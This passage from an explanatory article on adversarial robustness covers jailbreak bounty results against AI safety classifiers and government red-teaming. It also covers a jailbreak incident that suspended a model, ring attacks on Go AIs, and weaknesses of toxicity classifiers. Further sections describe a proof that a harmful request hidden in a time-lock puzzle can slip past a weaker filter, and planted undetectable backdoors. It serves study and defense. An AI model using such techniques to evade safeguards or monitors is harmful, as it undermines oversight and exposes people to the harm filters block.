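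| System | Testers' queries | High-risk failures | Failures per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Failures are so rare that the final version's single failure in 198,000 queries is weak evidence that it is better than the first system. At the first system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer versions together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides helps. The bounty rules and questions also changed partway through, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

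In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Paid testers of the two-stage version had also found no jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to every question. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The false alarm rate comes from live traffic. For one month, the final system scored conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of them, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this a shadow deployment, meaning the classifiers ran alongside the product without blocking anything. The rate shows how often the system would interrupt ordinary users, but not how often attackers would have beaten it.

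### What government testers found

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarizes two years of tests by the AI Security Institute, which tries to break companies' safeguards and helps to fix them. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a forty-fold increase. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. These were controlled tests by specialists, so they don't show how long an ordinary attacker would need.

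The Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also tested Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that they found blind spots, in one case by using an automated system to refine a weaker attack into a universal one, and that the company used these findings to improve its filters.

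UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that in February 2026 the Institute's automated search beat the strongest deployed classifiers but set off many flags in the process. Those flags are a reason to monitor across many interactions.

### Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists new classifiers for several subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. When one of them flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead.

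Anthropic said that government, private and internal teams had tested these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that an automated attacker, which could back up and try again whenever a classifier blocked it, succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple. Outside testers made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one.

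Fable 5 ran into trouble three days after its release. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. The government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the government's order the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

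It was never clear how serious the failure was. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the Amazon report, told reporters that the researchers had asked only what people defending their own systems would ask. She called the government's response "way out of line" in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

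People disagreed about whether the request was harmful at all, which is the problem of label preservation in a live system. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it works much like a stricter threshold. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that only get answers to requests within this margin from those that unlock something harmful, and it put the Amazon technique in the first group. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison with weaker models supports it.

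Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only the technique the classifier was built to stop. The new classifier also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Access returned on July 1.

The dispute also led to a proposal for grading jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scores each one from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores zero. One that helped a model discover the Log4Shell vulnerability in 2021 would therefore have been serious, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner now detects the vulnerability. An attack success rate would count both cases the same way.

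### The next version

By September 2026, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for that version says its cybersecurity classifiers use the same two stages, a probe followed by a separate classifier. Anthropic trained them adversarially by repeatedly adding attacks from its own automated attackers to the training data.

The internal attacker from the earlier tests, limited to 400 calls per attempt, did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It got no complete working exploit from the model alone and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic's review found that one was ordinary patching and the other ten consisted of separate requests that its policy allows.

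Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, partly because Anthropic now allows it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs, where Anthropic thinks attackers benefit more. Some of what counted as a jailbreak in June may therefore be permitted now.

Anthropic made a similar correction in biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, deliberately creating a blind spot for harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to detail the harmless uses it allows, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology-related requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and ambiguous requests, but it gives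 no figure for how many it misses.

### Looking across many conversations

A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately does not take an attacker's earlier attempts into account. UK AISI therefore recommends also looking for suspicious patterns across traffic. Its testers used accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

Counting flags works because a search produces far more flags than normal use. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the rate for the final version of Anthropic's system. If false alarms are independent, someone who has 1,000 harmless exchanges will get half a flag on average and has about a one in 6,000 chance of getting five or more. An adversary whose attempts set off the classifier half the time will reach five flags after about ten attempts.

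One user's false alarms aren't independent. When Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology questions, a count of flags would have singled out biologists. A company that watches for repeated flags needs a classifier with few systematic false alarms, or reviewers who can distinguish people searching for blind spots from people whose work triggers the classifier.

Monitoring can also address a weakness that doesn't show up in any single verdict. Trajectory Labs reported ten sets of requests in which each request was acceptable on its own, so a classifier that passed them all made no mistake under Anthropic's policy. Judging whether a set added up to something harmful requires looking at its requests together.

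Searching classifiers for blind spots does not protect traffic that no classifier checks. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for contractors' exchanges for 11 months. A search could not have revealed this, because the fault was in where Anthropic ran the classifiers.

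## Why do blind spots come back?

New searches keep finding blind spots in patched models, both in Go and in moderation. Researchers have several explanations, which suggest different remedies. More examples should help a model that has seen too few of something, but more data of the same kind probably won't help one that relies on cues an adversary can easily change.

### Rings are rare in self-play

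KataGo's creator, Wu, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. Information in a convolutional network travels from neighbour to neighbour, so the network can count liberties by passing a running total along a group. If the total arriving from the east is three and the current stone touches one more empty point, the network passes four to the west. This counts each liberty once in a group with a branching shape, but in a ring the total can go all the way round and add the same liberties again, so the network might count twelve liberties when there are only six.

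To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of the points it had already counted, which would use some of its capacity. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. The simpler method is almost always right, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

Wu tested the idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports similar evidence from the network's activations. The team compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activations were similar through layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed those channels much as breaking the ring did.

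The vision transformer is evidence against part of this theory, because it lost to rings too, even though it doesn't need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* therefore names self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself has an opponent with the same strength and the same errors. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither will try to capture it, so the games won't correct the error.

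Training against a varied population of opponents might help, as it did for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, though it takes more compute. Neither Go team tried this.

### One flaw among many

The missing data is hard to supply because rings vary in many ways. The inner group may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may have a large eye (an enclosed empty space), a small one or none, and may share liberties with its neighbours. Even ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 kinds of ring position.

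An adversary is rewarded for winning, so once it finds one kind of flaw it can exploit, it has little reason to look for others. According to Wu, this is why each adversary ends up exploiting one flaw, chosen more or less by chance. A patch closes that flaw, and the next adversary finds another.

A commenter in the online discussion of the attack suggested that forgetting might also play a part. KataGo might learn to avoid rings in one corner, forget this while learning about the next corner, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. The results of the nine rounds of attack and defence don't fit this explanation well. The final program still beat the earlier adversaries in nearly all games, probably because its training data included games from every round.

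Those rounds also show that a shortage of examples can't be the only cause. KataGo played 18% of its training games against adversaries that used rings and still did not learn a general rule. In the interview that Go Magic published, Wu contrasts this with how people learn. Players use a rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A ring breaks this rule because it can survive on two eyes that both look false. This confuses people at first, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it. A neural network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

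The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, has a slightly different cause. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where it is harmless. Playing it is a mistake only when the superko rule forbids the recapture, and that rule almost never affects the result of a game. Wu found that the network's outputs didn't change when he switched to a different version of the rule. So KataGo had plenty of examples of the shape, but it learned from them that the shape was always safe.

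### Cues that are easy to change

A model can also fail because it has learned something true. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any number that can be computed from an input x. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when the average of

y × f(x)

is above zero, because it then tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each input. Suppose the average is 0.1 and the adversary can shift the feature by 0.2. The average falls to −0.1, and a cue that used to help now points the wrong way.

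To test whether models rely on such features, the team made changes to photographs that were too small for people to notice but made a standard model misclassify them. A picture of a dog might become a "cat". The team relabelled every altered picture with the model's wrong answer, so the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

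On a dataset with ten kinds of object, the new model was right 63% of the time, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, images of each class were always given the same wrong label, so the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. The new model was still right 44% of the time. It could only have learned this from the nearly invisible patterns, which must therefore carry real information about what is in a photograph.

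If this is right, a replacement model trained on the same data will tend to have the same weakness. The hypothesis would also explain why an input that fools one model often fools others.

The explanation doesn't cover every case, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*) trained four more copies of each model from different random starting points and checked whether an altered image affected them too. If it did, the alteration had probably changed a shared feature; otherwise, they called it a bug of one particular model. Bugs made up a sizable share of the successful attacks when the alterations were very small, but larger alterations mostly changed shared features. Bugs were also fragile, since small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct answer about 86% of the time on images built to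 fool one model but not its copies.

Adversarial training protected well against bugs, but it failed once the alterations were large enough to change predictive features. This may partly explain why patches work on some failures and not others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the fragile patterns are as useful as ordinary features, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

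### Words as cues

Vocabulary is the obvious fragile cue for a toxicity classifier. Insulting words do predict toxicity, but a writer can leave them out of a toxic comment or use them to condemn an insult. The earlier tests on counter-speech and reclaimed slurs fit this explanation well.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the cue inside the model. Switching off one of the 144 attention heads in their RoBERTa classifier, which was trained on human-written comments, reduced accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3% on a test set that was half toxic. Word-swapping attacks exploited this head most, and switching it off raised accuracy on the altered texts by 70 percentage points. In the classifiers trained on the machine-written ToxiGen statements, which contain fewer obvious insults, switching off a single head never reduced accuracy on ordinary text by much more than half a percentage point.

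As with the two-head patch, much of that gain probably came from the model flagging fewer texts. But the result suggests that retraining on altered texts hurt this classifier's ordinary accuracy because the attacks work through a part of the model that ordinary classification depends on.

The most exploited head was the same for both datasets. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this to the model's architecture. Both classifiers also started from the same pretrained RoBERTa, so they may have inherited the weakness from it. If so, new moderation data alone might not remove it.

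Recent guard models still have some trouble with harmful-sounding words in harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests a guard designed to weigh the case for and against flagging a prompt. On a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with harmful-sounding language, the guard missed 3.3% of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones.

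### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If fragile cues are useful, a model that ignores them may become less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this must happen in a simple artificial task. Each input has one sturdy cue, which is right with probability p, and many weak cues, each barely better than chance. Averaging enough weak cues gives the correct answer more than 99% of the time. But an adversary who can shift every weak cue slightly can make the average give the wrong answer.

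They showed that if a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most δ, its accuracy against this adversary is at most

p ÷ (1 − p) × δ

When p is 0.95, the first part is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack. One that is 96% accurate on ordinary inputs can reach 76% under attack, and one that uses only the sturdy cue is 95% accurate on both. More training data doesn't change this, because the conflict is in the task itself.

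The proof assumes that no sturdy cue is good enough alone. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) challenges that assumption for real images. It proves that if inputs from different classes are always at least a certain distance apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists any change smaller than half that distance. The paper also finds that several standard image datasets are separated this way. It does not prove that training will find such a classifier.

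Moderation probably falls between these cases. When everyone agrees that a post is a threat, a perfect classifier could in principle recognize it in any wording. But when annotators disagree about hostility phrased as argument, no cue can match the labels perfectly, and a model may gain a little accuracy by learning the annotators' habits or topics that happen to correlate with one label.

A practical tradeoff can appear even in Go, although the researchers argue that the game itself involves no such conflict. KataGo lost some strength over its nine rounds of training, perhaps because its capacity and training time were limited and it had to use some of both on rings.

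Dinan and colleagues' offensive-language classifier became much less precise after three rounds of retraining, but retraining did not increase false alarms in Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier.

Any model with a threshold also has a separate trade-off between missed harm and false alarms. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models and finds that some, including the ShieldGemma series, block a lot of safe content, while others let too much unsafe content through. A patch that makes a model flag more can look like an improvement in robustness when it has only reduced missed harm by adding false alarms.

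### Are larger models harder to fool?

Larger models might have fewer blind spots because they learn better cues. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, the nonprofit that also ran the Go patching experiments, tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They trained classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam and sorting film reviews, using models from two language model families that ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They then attacked the classifiers by adding a short string of tokens to each input without changing its correct label.

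Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, the main white-box attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. On spam, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. On the task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference.

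Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, which is more evidence that robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute in total.

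The models had trained against attack strings at the end of the input, so the team then tested them with the string in other positions. Scale helped the models generalize to a small change in position, but not to a large one. When the string appeared 90% of the way through the input, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. When it appeared at the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

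To compare the two sides' costs, the team measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slope s of this line means that doubling the defender's compute multiplies the attacker's cost by

2^s

If s is 0.5, for example, the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much compute to keep up when the defender doubles its compute. The slope s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains an advantage when both sides double their compute.

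Attacks on larger models also took more compute at the same level of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. That is a long extrapolation, because their adversarially trained models had at most about 12 billion parameters and the attacks added strings of tokens rather than rewriting the text. Defenders would also have to train against the right kind of attack, as the failure against strings added at the beginning shows.

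### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Some limits would remain even with ideal training. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some chatbots, a filter that checks prompts before they reach the chatbot cannot work if it runs much faster than the chatbot does.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for sending messages that nobody can read until later. The sender can lock a message quickly, but opening it takes a long, fixed amount of computation that running more computers in parallel doesn't speed up. In the standard version, the solver squares a number many times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. The sender knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give n and can use them to skip most of the squarings.

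In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides it in the random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The chatbot has time to open the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't. The filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one, so it can block the attack only by blocking innocent prompts too.

This assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the chatbot and cannot inspect its internals, and that the chatbot searches prompts for puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. They point out that contrived-looking weaknesses have become real ones before, as in 2016, when thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

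The theorem has little relevance to ordinary content classifiers. A puzzle hidden in a social media post harms nobody, because readers can't solve it. And when classifiers wrongly flag counter-speech, the cause isn't a lack of computing time. The theorem also doesn't cover guards that read a chatbot's internal activations, as the probes in Anthropic's newest classifiers do. The paper concludes that safety requires this kind of access.

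The second main theorem concerns filters that check the chatbot's answers. Even a filter that runs for longer than the chatbot can fail, but only because the proof defines harm in a way that takes too long to evaluate. This result could matter for a complex business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, but it doesn't apply to an insult that any reader would recognize.

### Flaws that someone has planted

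Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who worked on the filtering result, had earlier studied flaws that a model's maker inserts on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which she wrote with three colleagues, showed how a dishonest company could train a classifier that behaves normally unless an input carries a secret signal, in which case it gives whatever verdict the company wants.

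One version uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The classifier changes its verdict when small details of the input form a valid signature. Somebody who can query the classifier but lacks the key has practically no chance of finding such an input, whatever search method they use. For certain simple kinds of network, the team showed how to hide a flaw even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. Both versions rely on standard cryptographic assumptions or close variants of them.

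A platform that buys a classifier from a company it doesn't trust therefore can't rule out a planted flaw by testing, and retraining doesn't necessarily remove one. Testing has a better chance of finding natural blind spots, because nobody has hidden them behind a key. An adversary that started from random play found the ring weakness, though it took a lot of compute.
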